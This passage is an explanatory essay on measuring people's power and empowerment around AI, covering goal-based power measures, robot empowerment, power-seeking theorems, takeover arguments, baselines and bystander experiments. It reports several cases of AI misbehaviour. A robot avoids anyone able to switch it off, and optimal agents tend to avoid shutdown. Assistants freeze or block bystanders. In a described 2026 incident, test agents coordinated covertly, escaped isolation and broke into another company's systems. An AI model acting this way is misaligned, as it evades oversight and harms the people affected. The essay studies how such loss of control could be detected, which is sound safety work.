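In simulations, the measure tracked the leader's success fairly well. In one game, two agents had to gather apples together. With a cooperative partner, the leader earned 94 per cent of the possible reward, and its immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, it earned 4 per cent of the reward and its immediate choice averaged 19 per cent. In a game of tag, helpers that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained to raise the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward, perhaps because choice gave them feedback at every step rather than only when the leader was caught.

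A failure on a small grid is more instructive for detecting disempowerment. The leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end passage and could have fetched it without help. With a short horizon, the helper sometimes stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few places to go next. With a longer horizon and more weight on the future, the helper stayed out of the way. An observer relying on the short-horizon measure would have concluded that the helper was protecting the leader's choice while it was keeping the leader from the only thing it wanted.

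### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham build their measure from goals, so that whether people would get what they set out to get is part of the definition. A *goal* is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Her *capability* for a goal g in state s is 1 if s already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is

C(g, s) = γ × the expected value of C(g, s′),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the process ends without reaching the goal, the capability is zero. Written out over many steps, this is the probability that she attains the goal, with later success counting for less. The expectation is over what she would actually do if she had that goal, mistakes included, and over what other people and the AI would do. Her individual power is then

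I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over every goal on a list of possible ones and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1.

Suppose Ana's four goals are to be in each of the four rooms. This example ignores discounting and the goal of being in the corridor, which she already satisfies. If she can get into any room for certain, each capability is 1 and her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. When the AI locks the workshop, her power falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the same as her empowerment. If all four doors work but each lets her in only half the time, then with ζ = 2 each goal contributes 0.5², or a quarter. The sum is 1, so her power is log₂ 1, or zero.

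Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from seven axioms, which do their work in stages:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, regardless of which goals they are. It rises continuously with each capability, an equally attainable goal on both sides never affects a comparison, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. These four axioms force power to be an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
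- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore rise faster than in proportion to the capability. With ζ at 2, goals at 60 and 40 per cent sum to 0.52, while two goals at 50 per cent sum to 0.50.
- Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. Only a power function, capability raised to some ζ above 1, satisfies this as well.
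- When two parts of life don't affect each other, power in both together is the sum of the power in each. This requires the logarithm. A free choice among four rooms and a separate free choice between two suppliers make eight combined goals, and 2 bits plus 1 bit is 3 bits.

The axioms for capability are less restrictive. They require capability to be 0 for unreachable goals and 1 for attained ones, and to depend in a regular way on the capabilities one step later. Many formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

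The value of ζ is also a choice. One of their reasons for setting it to 2 is symmetry. If chance alone decides which of four rooms Ana ends up in, she attains each goal with probability one quarter, and her power is −2 bits, the negative of the 2 bits she has when she decides everything herself. (Their full definition rules out negative values by requiring the list to include a goal that the current state satisfies.) The symmetry is neat, but setting ζ to 2 also has odd results. Someone with four doors that each open half the time has zero bits, and so does someone with a single door that always opens, though only the first can influence which room she ends up in.

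The choice of ζ can also reverse a ranking. Ji and colleagues compare two reliable outcomes with three that each succeed 80 per cent of the time. With ζ at 2, the two reliable outcomes score higher, at 1 bit compared with 0.94 bits. At any value below about 1.8, the three unreliable outcomes score higher.

### How the goal measure relates to channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 3 connects their measure to empowerment for a single decision. It assumes that each possible outcome is a goal, that the person always takes the action most likely to bring about the outcome she wants, and that ζ is 1. Her individual power is then at least as large as the channel capacity from her action to the outcome. For larger ζ it is at least as large as the maximum of

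I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A),

where S′ is the outcome. This is the information her action carries, minus a penalty for how unpredictable the outcome remains once she has acted.

Suppose each of Ana's doors leads to the intended room half the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random. The channel capacity, which is how most researchers calculate empowerment, is then 0.21 bits. With ζ at 1, her power is 1 bit, which is above the capacity. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, her power is 0 bits. That is above the penalized version of the capacity (−1.58 bits) but below the capacity itself, so at this value their measure is not an upper limit on empowerment as usually calculated.

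When people make mistakes, even the weaker relation fails. Suppose all four doors work reliably, but the signs are in a language Ana can't read, so she picks at random. She attains each goal a quarter of the time, and with ζ at 1 her power is zero. The channel capacity is still 2 bits, because it measures what she could do with the doors, whether or not she would do it. The penalized version is also 2 bits, since each door always leads to the same result.

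This sensitivity to knowledge and skill is the main advantage of the goal-based measure. If Ana believes that her purchasing agent obeys her but it reverses every order, her capability for getting either supplier with a single order is zero. Some kinds of help also raise this measure without changing channel capacity. Suppose she places the wrong order by accident one time in ten. In a model by Heitzig and Potham, the AI can act at once or ask her to confirm first, and she makes mistakes in confirming at the same rate. If γ is 0.99 and ζ is 2, her power is 0.67 bits when the AI acts at once and 0.89 bits when it asks for one confirmation. Asking twice would lower her power slightly because of the delay. A measure that counts only what Ana could do gives 1 bit whether or not the AI asks.

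To be this sensitive, the measure has to rely on a model of human behaviour, so errors in the model lead to errors in the measurement. In one version that Heitzig and Potham sketch, people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect calculation, with their own beliefs about what others will do. A modeller who overestimates how well people understand an AI will also overestimate those people's power around it. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" about human behaviour in particular.

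The observer also needs a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract one from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that nobody has to find out what a particular person wants. They acknowledge that the list can distort the result, for instance if it splits some goals into many more variants than others, and that this can happen by accident or through manipulation.

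### A thousand brands of soap and no vote

Imagine one person who can choose among a thousand brands of soap but has no vote, and another who has only ten brands but can vote. To make the vote count as much as possible, suppose that it alone decides which of two candidates governs. Most people would say that the voter has more power. The table shows the results for ζ = 2. The error-prone chooser picks correctly between two options 99 per cent of the time but makes more mistakes as the number of wrong options grows, following the rule Heitzig and Potham use in their analysis of long menus.

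| Measure | 1,000 soaps, no vote | 10 soaps and a deciding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Number of combined options | 1,000 | 20 |
| Empowerment | 9.97 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, perfect chooser | 9.97 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, error-prone chooser | 3.05 bits | 4.04 bits |
| The same, with "have soap" as the only soap goal | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |

Counting options and channel capacity both favour the soap by a wide margin. The goal-based measure agrees if the person never makes a mistake. For the error-prone chooser it favours the vote, because she finds the brand she wants only 9 per cent of the time among a thousand, which leaves her with slightly less power than a choice of ten would. The importance of the vote plays no part in this result. Heitzig and Potham show that for such a person power peaks at a certain number of options, here 99 brands, and falls beyond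 it. With 99 brands and no vote she would have 4.66 bits, and the measure would favour the soap again.

The last row favours the vote for a better reason, which is that the thousand brands all serve one purpose. But that result depends entirely on the list of goals, and somebody had to decide to include candidates and leave out brands of soap. Heitzig and Potham consider avoiding such decisions by making every possible state a goal, which would put all thousand brands back on the list. Their first axiom prevents them from counting one goal for more than another, so they can account for a goal's importance only by including it or leaving it out. They also mention replacing the plain sum with one weighted by beliefs about what people want. That would handle the soap much as Kreps's formula does, but it would require the knowledge about people's goals that the measure was meant to do without.

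An ordinary vote scores far lower on these measures than the table suggests. Suppose a voter has a one in ten thousand chance of deciding an election that is otherwise a toss-up. Taking away her vote then lowers her empowerment by about seven billionths of a bit. If she never makes mistakes, her goal-attainment power falls by 0.0003 bits, several hundred times less than she would gain from having an eleventh brand of soap to choose from. Much of a vote's importance comes from what voters can do together, which a measure of one person at a time leaves out. Heitzig and Potham note that one could instead define a group's power by the goals its members could attain jointly. Voters who acted together could choose either candidate, so by that measure abolishing the election would lower their power by one bit.

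## How people's power and an AI's power move together or apart

The case for monitoring people's power assumes that an AI's gains in power show up as people's losses. That would be true if the total amount of power were fixed, and an observer could then infer the AI's gains from people's losses. But if the total can grow, an AI could become far more powerful while every person's measured power stayed the same or even rose.

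In their proposal to replace Asimov's laws, Salge and Polani calculated a robot's power and a person's power in the same simulated worlds, so their work is a useful first test of whether the two move together.

### A robot, a person and the influence between them

Salge and Polani's proposal uses three quantities, all of them channel capacities. *Robot empowerment* stands in for self-preservation, since a broken or switched-off robot has none. *Human empowerment* stands in for the ban on harm. *Transfer empowerment* stands in for obedience. It is measured from one agent's actions to what another agent senses, in this case from the person's actions to what the robot senses.

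In one simulation, researchers mapped the empowerment of a robot that moves among obstacles and switches off whenever it is within a set distance of a person. Its empowerment is zero inside that distance and low just outside, because the person might come closer during the next few steps. How low depends on how well the robot can predict the person's movements. If it knows which way they are heading, it can keep more of its empowerment close to them by staying behind them. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore stay away from anyone able to switch it off, even though nobody had programmed it to avoid shutdown.

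The laser simulation maps the person's empowerment instead. It peaks when the robot blocks the beam and is low when the robot is right next to the person, where it would get in the way. Beyond a certain distance, the robot's position makes no difference.

A robot that followed only these two quantities could drift away from people, and Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment partly to prevent that. In the shutdown simulation, transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person, at the distance where a step forward or back decides whether the robot can move. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view of the person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot can see the person without being close enough to shut down. Any consistent response would do in place of copying, because the person could learn which movements produce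 which response and so act through the robot.

Salge and Polani also describe a more complicated test, a game companion that Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues built in 2016. When the companion maximized only its own empowerment, it would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had few moves. It did follow once the programmers added transfer empowerment from the companion to the player. In one fight, enemies threatened both characters. The companion first dodged its own death, letting the player take minor damage, and then dealt with the enemies. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to protect itself before a human, but a player might reasonably give up one health point to keep a companion.

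For real robots, Salge and Polani usually prefer to measure transfer empowerment from the person to the robot. A robot that maximized its influence on people would have an incentive to take control away from them.

Salge and Polani attach several caveats to the proposal. A robot that protects human empowerment might stop a bullet, but it would have to look much further ahead to accept something like an environmental law, which restricts what people can do now to prevent damage later. It would also have to recognize people and know what they can do and perceive. Salge and Polani do not claim that the three quantities amount to a complete ethics, or that anyone knows how to weigh them against each other. Putting human empowerment strictly first would not work, because a robot can nearly always raise it a little further and would never act on the other two.

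They conjecture that the problem of weighting might disappear over a long enough horizon. People build robots to extend their own options, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would protect itself and respond to people simply because both raise human empowerment. None of their simulations tests this idea. If it is right, an AI's power and people's power would often rise together, but a robot would also have grounds to resist being switched off whenever it predicted that people would need it later.

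### Sharing control of one thing

In the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring where the person gains influence over the robot. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a particular shared variable, such as the robot's position, is a limited resource. If one agent controls it fully, the other has no control over it.

If Ana and an AI choose their actions independently, the information Ana's choices carry about a shared variable plus the information the AI's choices carry about it cannot exceed the variable's entropy. A lock that is either open or shut has at most 1 bit of entropy, so if Ana's choices account for all of it, the AI's choices carry no information about the lock.

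That limit applies to effective empowerment, which depends on how both agents actually behave. Empowerment can exceed it. For example, a corridor light might have a switch at each end, one for Ana and one for the AI, with either switch able to change the light. If the AI leaves its switch alone, Ana can set the light as she likes, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. The AI also has 1 bit if Ana leaves her switch alone. Adding these separately calculated figures gives 2 bits of control over a light that can only be on or off. If both flipped their switches at random, neither could determine the result, and each would have zero empowerment. Adding separate measurements for people and an AI therefore may not give a meaningful total, even when they are competing for the same thing.

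Power as a whole is even less limited, because agents can create new things to control. If the AI builds a fifth room and gives Ana the key, she gains an option without anyone losing one.

### Measuring the AI's side

The best-known measure of an AI's own power comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which calls it POWER, in capitals. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from its current state if it acted perfectly. Each goal takes the form of a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to every state. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

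POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the largest total reward that the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets the better of two random draws, which averages 2/3. A robot in Ana's corridor that must choose one of the four rooms and stay there has a POWER of 4/5. If somebody locks one room, its POWER falls to 3/4.

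The paper proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Here "most" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open. Suppose the robot could also end up in a cupboard where it stays switched off, so that there are five places where it could finish. If its goal is drawn at random, the cupboard is the best of the five only one time in five, so a robot that acted perfectly would avoid being switched off the other four times.

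More POWER is not always better for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to a choice of three end states and another leads to only two of them. The first route has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a longer way to the two end states that both routes reach.

The theorems also assume that agents act perfectly, which trained systems rarely do, and they consider goals produced by shuffling rewards, which is not how developers choose goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of perfect action by studying decision-making that ranges from optimal to random. For people's power, the more important gap is that the original theorems do not cover what happens to anyone other than the agent. The original paper conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources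 at the expense of others, but it acknowledges that researchers do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

### What turns an AI's gain into people's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes *power over* somebody, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from *power to* do things in general. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain *power to* without disempowering others. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and so can the patients.

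The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. This is power *to*, which is also the kind that POWER measures. Inferring that people will be disempowered because one side's power is the other's loss switches to a different meaning of the word. Bales also points out that power could be numerically zero-sum only if gains and losses cancelled out in a common unit. The measures above do not provide one, since somebody with no choice has an empowerment of 0 bits and a POWER of 1/2.

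Bales finds two better arguments. One is that an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This argument applies only to AIs within a certain range of ability. A weak AI could not overpower people, while a very strong one might not need their labour or be threatened by their interference. Even within that range, the AI might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, since force is risky and invites retaliation.

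The other argument does not depend on such a range. An AI that acquires land, minerals or factories may leave less for people, and one that uses them to reshape the world may make it harder to live in. The harm depends largely on how broad the AI's goals are. A system asked for advice on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one told to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no deadline, can always use more.

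Altogether, Bales identifies ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies:

- **Goals.** Some AI systems pursue goals, and some of these goals are broad. People cannot control them well enough to keep them compatible with human flourishing, and the goals give the systems reason to seek power.
- **Ability.** Some of these systems are much more capable than people at the tasks that matter. They outnumber people, and people voluntarily hand them a good deal of power.
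- **Circumstances.** There is a range of ability in which an AI can overpower people but still needs their labour or has reason to fear them. Force works better than cooperation, and AI systems gain resources in ways that leave others with less.

People could lose power without all ten claims being true, and even all ten together would not make that loss certain. Bales thinks the existing arguments for the claims are speculative. The claims about circumstances matter most for a measure of people's power. If an AI gains power by trading or inventing, people's measured power may rise at the same time.

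Bales also separates three kinds of loss, which would affect the measures differently. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, and it should lower their empowerment or goal-attainment power. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilization, and it might not lower either measure. In one of his scenarios, people live well on Earth and keep most of its resources while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy, so each person might have as many options as today. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, which an AI can have without ever using it.

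### Four combinations

The table below gives numbers for the different cases in the corridor. The AI's control is the channel capacity from its lock settings to the state of the doors. As in the earlier corridor example, a locked door no longer counts among Ana's actions. The last column gives her empowerment if the AI used its locks to restrict her as much as it could.

| What the AI does | AI's control over the doors (bits) | Ana's empowerment, as the AI now behaves (bits) | Ana's empowerment, if the AI did its worst (bits) |
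|---|---|---|---|
| Controls no locks | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fits a lock to the workshop and keeps it locked | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Opens a storeroom whose lock it controls, and leaves it unlocked | 1 | 2.32 | 2 |
| Jams the workshop door by accident | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Fits locks to all four doors and leaves them unlocked | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When the AI locks the workshop, its power rises and Ana's falls, which is the pattern that the case for monitoring people's power relies on. But the AI gains 1 bit, while Ana loses only 0.42. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a game character that raises its own empowerment and lowers the player's. It also maximizes transfer empowerment to the player, which keeps it close enough to interfere and makes it a convincing opponent. But its programmers made the player's loss part of its objective, so its behaviour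 doesn't show that an AI with a different objective would also lower people's empowerment.

The storeroom gives both Ana and the AI more power. Bales's example of the cancer cure is a similar case, and so is the robot that blocks the laser, if people can also direct it to other tasks. Someone who tracked only the AI's growing power would raise a false alarm in these cases. Tracking Ana's power would correctly show that she is better off for now, though someone else may be worse off as a result.

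The jammed door reduces Ana's empowerment as much as the locked one, but the AI gains no control from it. An unpredictable robot, like a purchasing agent that gets orders wrong at random, also lowers a person's empowerment without gaining any itself. Measuring people's empowerment is most useful in these cases, because an observer looking for an AI that was amassing control would find nothing.

In the last row, the AI gains more control than in any other row, but Ana's empowerment is still 2 bits because she can walk into any of four rooms. It would be the same whether the AI intended to leave the doors open forever or lock them all tomorrow.

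An AI can also gain power in this way without changing anything in the building. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a version of POWER for agents that have not yet learned to reach every outcome available to them. In one example there are five possible end states, two of them very hard to find. With rewards drawn as before, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the five, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five, though only its knowledge has changed. If an AI learned to open every lock in the building but did not use the skill, measuring Ana's power would not reveal the AI's gain.

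### Measuring against the worst the AI could do

An observer could try to catch this kind of power by asking what Ana could still do if the AI turned against her. Her worst-case empowerment is

min Eₙ(s | π),

where π ranges over all the policies that the AI could follow, and Eₙ(s | π) is Ana's empowerment over n steps if it follows that one. With locks on all four doors, the lowest value is zero. The difference between her ordinary reading and this one, here the full 2 bits, is the part of her power that lasts only as long as the AI leaves it alone.

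There is a philosophical case for counting this as a loss. On the account of domination that Bales takes from Philip Pettit, having power over people requires only the ability to control them, even if it is never used. Robert Sparrow has argued that people should want to avoid being dominated by AI even in this sense. Bales concentrates on active domination, where the control is exercised, partly because he considers the unexercised kind relatively clear-cut. AI systems would plausibly be able to control people if they became capable and numerous enough, ran crucial military and economic systems, and used this position to gain wealth and political power.

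A worst-case reading is hard to use in practice because it would be very low wherever people depend on a capable AI, including where nothing will go wrong. Suppose an AI controls the locks in each of a thousand buildings, and in one of them it will eventually lock everybody in. The worst-case reading is zero in all thousand, so it gives 999 false alarms and one correct warning. The ordinary reading is 2 bits in all thousand, so it gives no warning about the building where people will be locked in. The worst-case reading would also be zero in a building where a human caretaker held a master key.

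Whether these alarms are false depends on what the observer wants to know. Anyone who accepts Pettit's account can say that all thousand buildings have a problem, but the alarms don't help identify which AI to switch off.

One way to reduce the alarms is to weight each policy by how likely it is. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI will lock every door before Ana moves, her empowerment is 1.98 bits. But the loss of 0.02 bits is only about a twentieth of what she would lose if the AI locked just the workshop, so a small chance of disaster is hard to distinguish from a minor nuisance. The calculation also requires an estimate of what the AI is likely to do, and measuring people was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need for one. Considering only the policies that the AI has followed in tests has a similar drawback, since it excludes anything a deceptive system avoided doing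 while people were watching.

A better option is to include what people could do in response. If Ana has a mechanical release for two of the four doors, the AI cannot keep her out of those rooms, and her worst-case empowerment is 1 bit. With a release on every door, it is 2 bits again. The measurement therefore differs between buildings with and without safeguards. If the releases take ten minutes to work, her worst-case empowerment is 0 bits over one minute and 2 bits over an hour, so comparing horizons shows how long she would be trapped.

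Used this way, worst-case empowerment is better suited to inspecting a design than to warning of an attack, though a fall is still informative. If the AI fitted its locks one at a time, Ana's worst-case reading would drop from 2 bits to 1.58 with the first lock, to 1 with the second, and to zero with the third, when she could be sure of entering only one room. Her ordinary reading would stay at 2 bits throughout. After the third lock, the worst-case reading could fall no further, so only the ordinary reading would change if the AI began to lock doors.

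Even inspections can require a lot of computation. Four locks can be set in 16 ways, which makes about a trillion possible sequences over ten steps, without counting policies that react to what Ana does. The observer also has to list what the AI could do, and may leave something out. In the table, Ana's worst case is 2 bits when the AI controls no locks, but the AI later jams a door by accident, which nobody had listed as a possible action.

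### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Harsh Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents were supposed to work in isolation but had started leaving notes for one another during training in May, and had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month.

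If someone had measured the empowerment of Hugging Face's staff and users in June, the result would probably have been normal, because the agents had not yet interfered with anything there. A worst-case measurement would have depended on which actions the observer thought the agents could take. An observer who believed that the agents were isolated would have listed no actions that could reach Hugging Face, and so would have found no danger. One who knew about the internet access would have found some danger, but would already have had reason enough to act without the measurement.

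Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). This is her personal judgement, and other experts may disagree. But she probably could not have reached that figure by measuring people's options, because nearly everyone had the same options after the attack as before it.

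Measuring the empowerment of OpenAI's own staff might have been more revealing. They could choose whether to isolate the agents. If that choice had determined whether the agents could communicate, as intended, the staff would have had 1 bit of empowerment over this outcome. Once the agents had a way round the barrier, they could communicate whichever option the staff chose, so the staff had zero. Shivam reports that OpenAI took the compromised system offline and rebuilt it in early July, which may have restored some control, but that the agents had found another route by 8 July. To detect the loss in May, an observer would have had to choose this outcome in advance and check what the agents were actually doing. A calculation based on how the barrier was meant to work would still have given 1 bit.

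## Deciding how much of a loss an AI caused

A fall in someone's empowerment counts against an AI only if the person would have kept more power without the AI's conduct. Measuring the loss therefore requires a *baseline*, an estimate of how much power the person would have had in that case. Several baselines are possible, and the choice between them can change whether an AI appears to have taken power from people or given it to them.

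### One building, four baselines

Suppose that last year a caretaker unlocked all eight rooms in Ana's building every morning. Then a flood ruined three. The owner dismissed the caretaker, fitted the other five rooms with electronic locks that stay shut unless opened, and put an AI in charge. The AI opens four rooms and keeps the fifth shut, so Ana's empowerment is now 2 bits.

| Baseline | Ana's empowerment under the baseline (bits) | Change the AI seems to have made (bits) |
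|---|---|---|
| Last year's situation | 3 | −1 |
| No AI, and the caretaker still at work | 2.32 | −0.32 |
| An AI that tosses a coin for each lock | 1.19 | +0.81 |
| An AI that does nothing | 0 | +2 |

Comparing Ana's position with last year's requires no guesswork, but it counts losses from the flood as losses caused by the AI. It also works poorly for changes that unfold over decades, which have no obvious starting year.

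The baseline without an AI is probably closest to what people mean when they ask how much they have lost because of AI. But to use it, the observer has to guess who would have done the job instead. If the owner would not have replaced the caretaker and would have left the new locks shut, this baseline would be 0 bits as well.

An inactive AI is easy to simulate, and Krakovna and colleagues used inaction as the baseline for their reachability penalty. But this baseline treats Ana's dependence on the AI as given. The caretaker is gone and every lock is shut by default, so any door the AI opens counts as a gain. The more people come to rely on an AI, the better it looks against this baseline, even if its arrival is the reason they have to rely on it.

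Researchers use a randomly acting assistant as a baseline in simulations because it has the same abilities as the trained one but no purpose, although nobody would install such an assistant. Yang and colleagues used this baseline in their study of bystanders, which affects what their results mean.

### A bystander's loss as a difference between two policies

Yang and colleagues define the disempowerment of a bystander as

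D(π, π_ref) = J(π_ref) − J(π),

where π is the trained assistant's policy and π_ref is the reference policy. J adds up the bystander's effective empowerment at every step, counting later steps slightly less, and averages the total over starting situations. If D is positive, the bystander has less power with the trained assistant than with the reference. For example, a bystander who had 1 bit at every step under the reference and half a bit under the trained assistant would have totals of 100 and 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, so D would be 50. Because J is a sum over time, a bystander who is shut in at first and has extra freedom later can come out even.

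They also prove a theorem about when such a loss is systematic, using *local trade-offs*, which are actions that help the user by at least some set amount and harm the bystander by at least another amount, δ. Let η (eta) be roughly the number of extra times the trained assistant takes such actions, compared with what the reference policy would do in the same states. The proof splits the bystander's total loss into a part due to these trade-offs, which is at least η × δ, and a part due to everything else the assistant does. If the assistant takes three extra actions that each harm the bystander by at least 2, the first part is at least 6, and the bystander loses overall unless the assistant's other behaviour offsets it.

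The theorem does little more than show how a bystander's loss adds up from many small trade-offs. Predicting how often trained assistants will choose those trade-offs requires experiments.

### How often the bystander lost power, and how

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of their five-by-five grid for each of four conditions, which differed in what the assistant could do. The simulated user and bystander planned routes to their own goals, and neither's reward depended on the other's, so the task gave them no reason to compete.

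When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, the bystander lost power in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the condition. When the assistant knew the user's goal and helped the user reach it, the bystander lost power in 49 to 96 per cent. This may be because an assistant working towards one goal has no reason to keep other routes open, whereas one that opens space for the user will sometimes open it for the bystander too. The rate did not rise steadily as the assistant gained abilities, so an observer could not have predicted the harm from those abilities alone.

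In an earlier version of the paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, an assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway that the bystander needed. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective gave it no reason to. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and reduced the bystander's power by about as much. Assistants with no body, which moved boxes from a distance, reduced the bystander's power too.

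Some of these bodiless assistants could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and they did so more often as training went on. Their objective covered only the user's empowerment. Freezing the bystander probably raised it because people in these grids cannot walk through each other, so a bystander who stays still gets in the way less. In the final case, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never frees them.

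The percentages depend on the program that generates the layouts. It starts the user in a cramped spot next to boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path to its goal, so the assistant always has boxes worth moving and the bystander usually starts with more freedom to lose. A random sample of homes or offices might give very different percentages.

The paper also reports no test of whether the loss in each layout was larger than chance variation. If any drop below the reference counts as disempowerment, sampling error alone could make an assistant with no real effect appear to disempower the bystander in up to half of the layouts. Sampling error could not produce a figure like 96 per cent, but it makes the range of 27 to 56 per cent hard to interpret. How common the effect is therefore remains uncertain, but it is real. In the earlier version's four example grids,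 the loss was statistically significant for each of the four measures of the user's power or choice that the assistants were trained to raise.

### What a random assistant does to the baseline

Whether the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander it never frees, or merely failed to help, depends on the reference policy. If the reference is an idle assistant, the bystander has lost nothing, because the box would have stayed where it was. If it is an assistant that moves at random, the bystander has lost some empowerment, because random pushing would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident.

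A random reference could have the opposite effect for freezing and hide harm. Yang and colleagues do not say whether their random assistant can freeze the bystander, but it can if it chooses among all its actions with equal odds. Suppose freezing is one of ten actions and the assistant cannot extend a freeze. On average, the bystander would be free for ten steps and then frozen for four, so it would be frozen 29 per cent of the time. A trained assistant that kept the bystander frozen 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise left things alone, would then seem to have given the bystander power. The same behaviour would count as a substantial loss if the reference were an idle assistant.

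Random movement can also lower the baseline in the conditions where the assistant has a body. People cannot walk through it, so an assistant that wanders at random will sometimes block the hallway itself.

The published rates could therefore be too high in layouts where the bystander needs help and too low where a random assistant gets in the way. Also reporting the results against an idle assistant would show how much this matters. This would take little compute, since an idle assistant needs no training and training one of the others takes about three minutes on a single graphics card.

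### What the estimates measure

The definition of D uses effective empowerment, which depends on how the bystander actually behaves. The algorithm in the paper's appendix instead estimates how much the bystander's final square reveals about their first action, giving each possible first action equal weight. For each first action, it runs many simulations in which the bystander takes that action and then moves at random, while everyone else moves at random throughout.

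The bystander's habits therefore play no part in the estimate. Because it is based on random actions, the estimate is a lower bound on full empowerment, the channel capacity, in a world where everybody else moves at random. The earlier version calls it a lower bound on effective empowerment, but somebody who always walks the same way has no effective empowerment and still gets a positive score. The results do reflect what the bystander could do, though only roughly, which weakens the earlier objection that they concern only the bystander's usual behaviour.

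Suppose Ana is in a long corridor and steps left or right three times. She can end up in four different places, so her empowerment three steps ahead is 2 bits. An estimate that treats only her first step as deliberate and the other two as random gives 0.31 bits, which is how much information her final position carries about that first step. This estimate can still fall when somebody confines her, but it leaves out most of what she could achieve by planning.

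The estimate assumes that the assistant, too, moves at random, regardless of its training. The score therefore reflects only what the assistant has already done, such as moving a box or starting a freeze, and not what it is about to do. An assistant that waited beside the hallway, ready to block it whenever the bystander approached, would not change the estimate until it acted. If the estimate simulated the trained assistant's own behaviour instead, it would change a few steps earlier.

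The estimate also counts only the bystander's position as an outcome, although the formal definition uses the state of the whole grid. It therefore omits any influence the bystander has over the rest of the grid.

### Training the assistant to help both people

Yang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by training the assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this joint objective on 110 variants of one grid. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, while the positions of the goal and of a key that each person has to collect first varied. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these variants, and they analysed the joint objective on those 106.

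With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, the bystander also collected more reward and the user collected significantly less.

Choosing layouts where the original assistant had failed makes any alternative look better, but the effect is small here because the selection excluded only four layouts, all with the goal in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. The larger limitation is that the 106 layouts share the same walls and boxes, so they are closer to one test with small variations than to 106 separate tests. They also do not come from the random layouts used for the main results.

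The improvement over the random baseline was also small, averaging 2.08 per cent in the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose. The earlier version first sorted layouts by whether the bystander had lost power and then tested each group, so a significant rise in the group that had gained is hardly surprising. Its numbers are also inconsistent. In the main text the bystander gains in 52 per cent of layouts, but an appendix lists 51 layouts with a gain and 55 without, which would be 48 per cent. In the more reliable comparison across all 106 layouts, the bystander had significantly more power with the joint objective than with the assistant trained for the user alone.

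Whether the remedy harms the user also depends on the baseline. In the original version of the grid, the remedy left the user with less power and reward than a fully devoted assistant would, but more than a random one would. An appendix to the current version suggests that giving up some of the user's reward to protect a bystander may fit society's values better, but leaves open whose interests an assistant should serve. The remedy would also be hard to apply in a place with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

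### Comparing robots in a crowd

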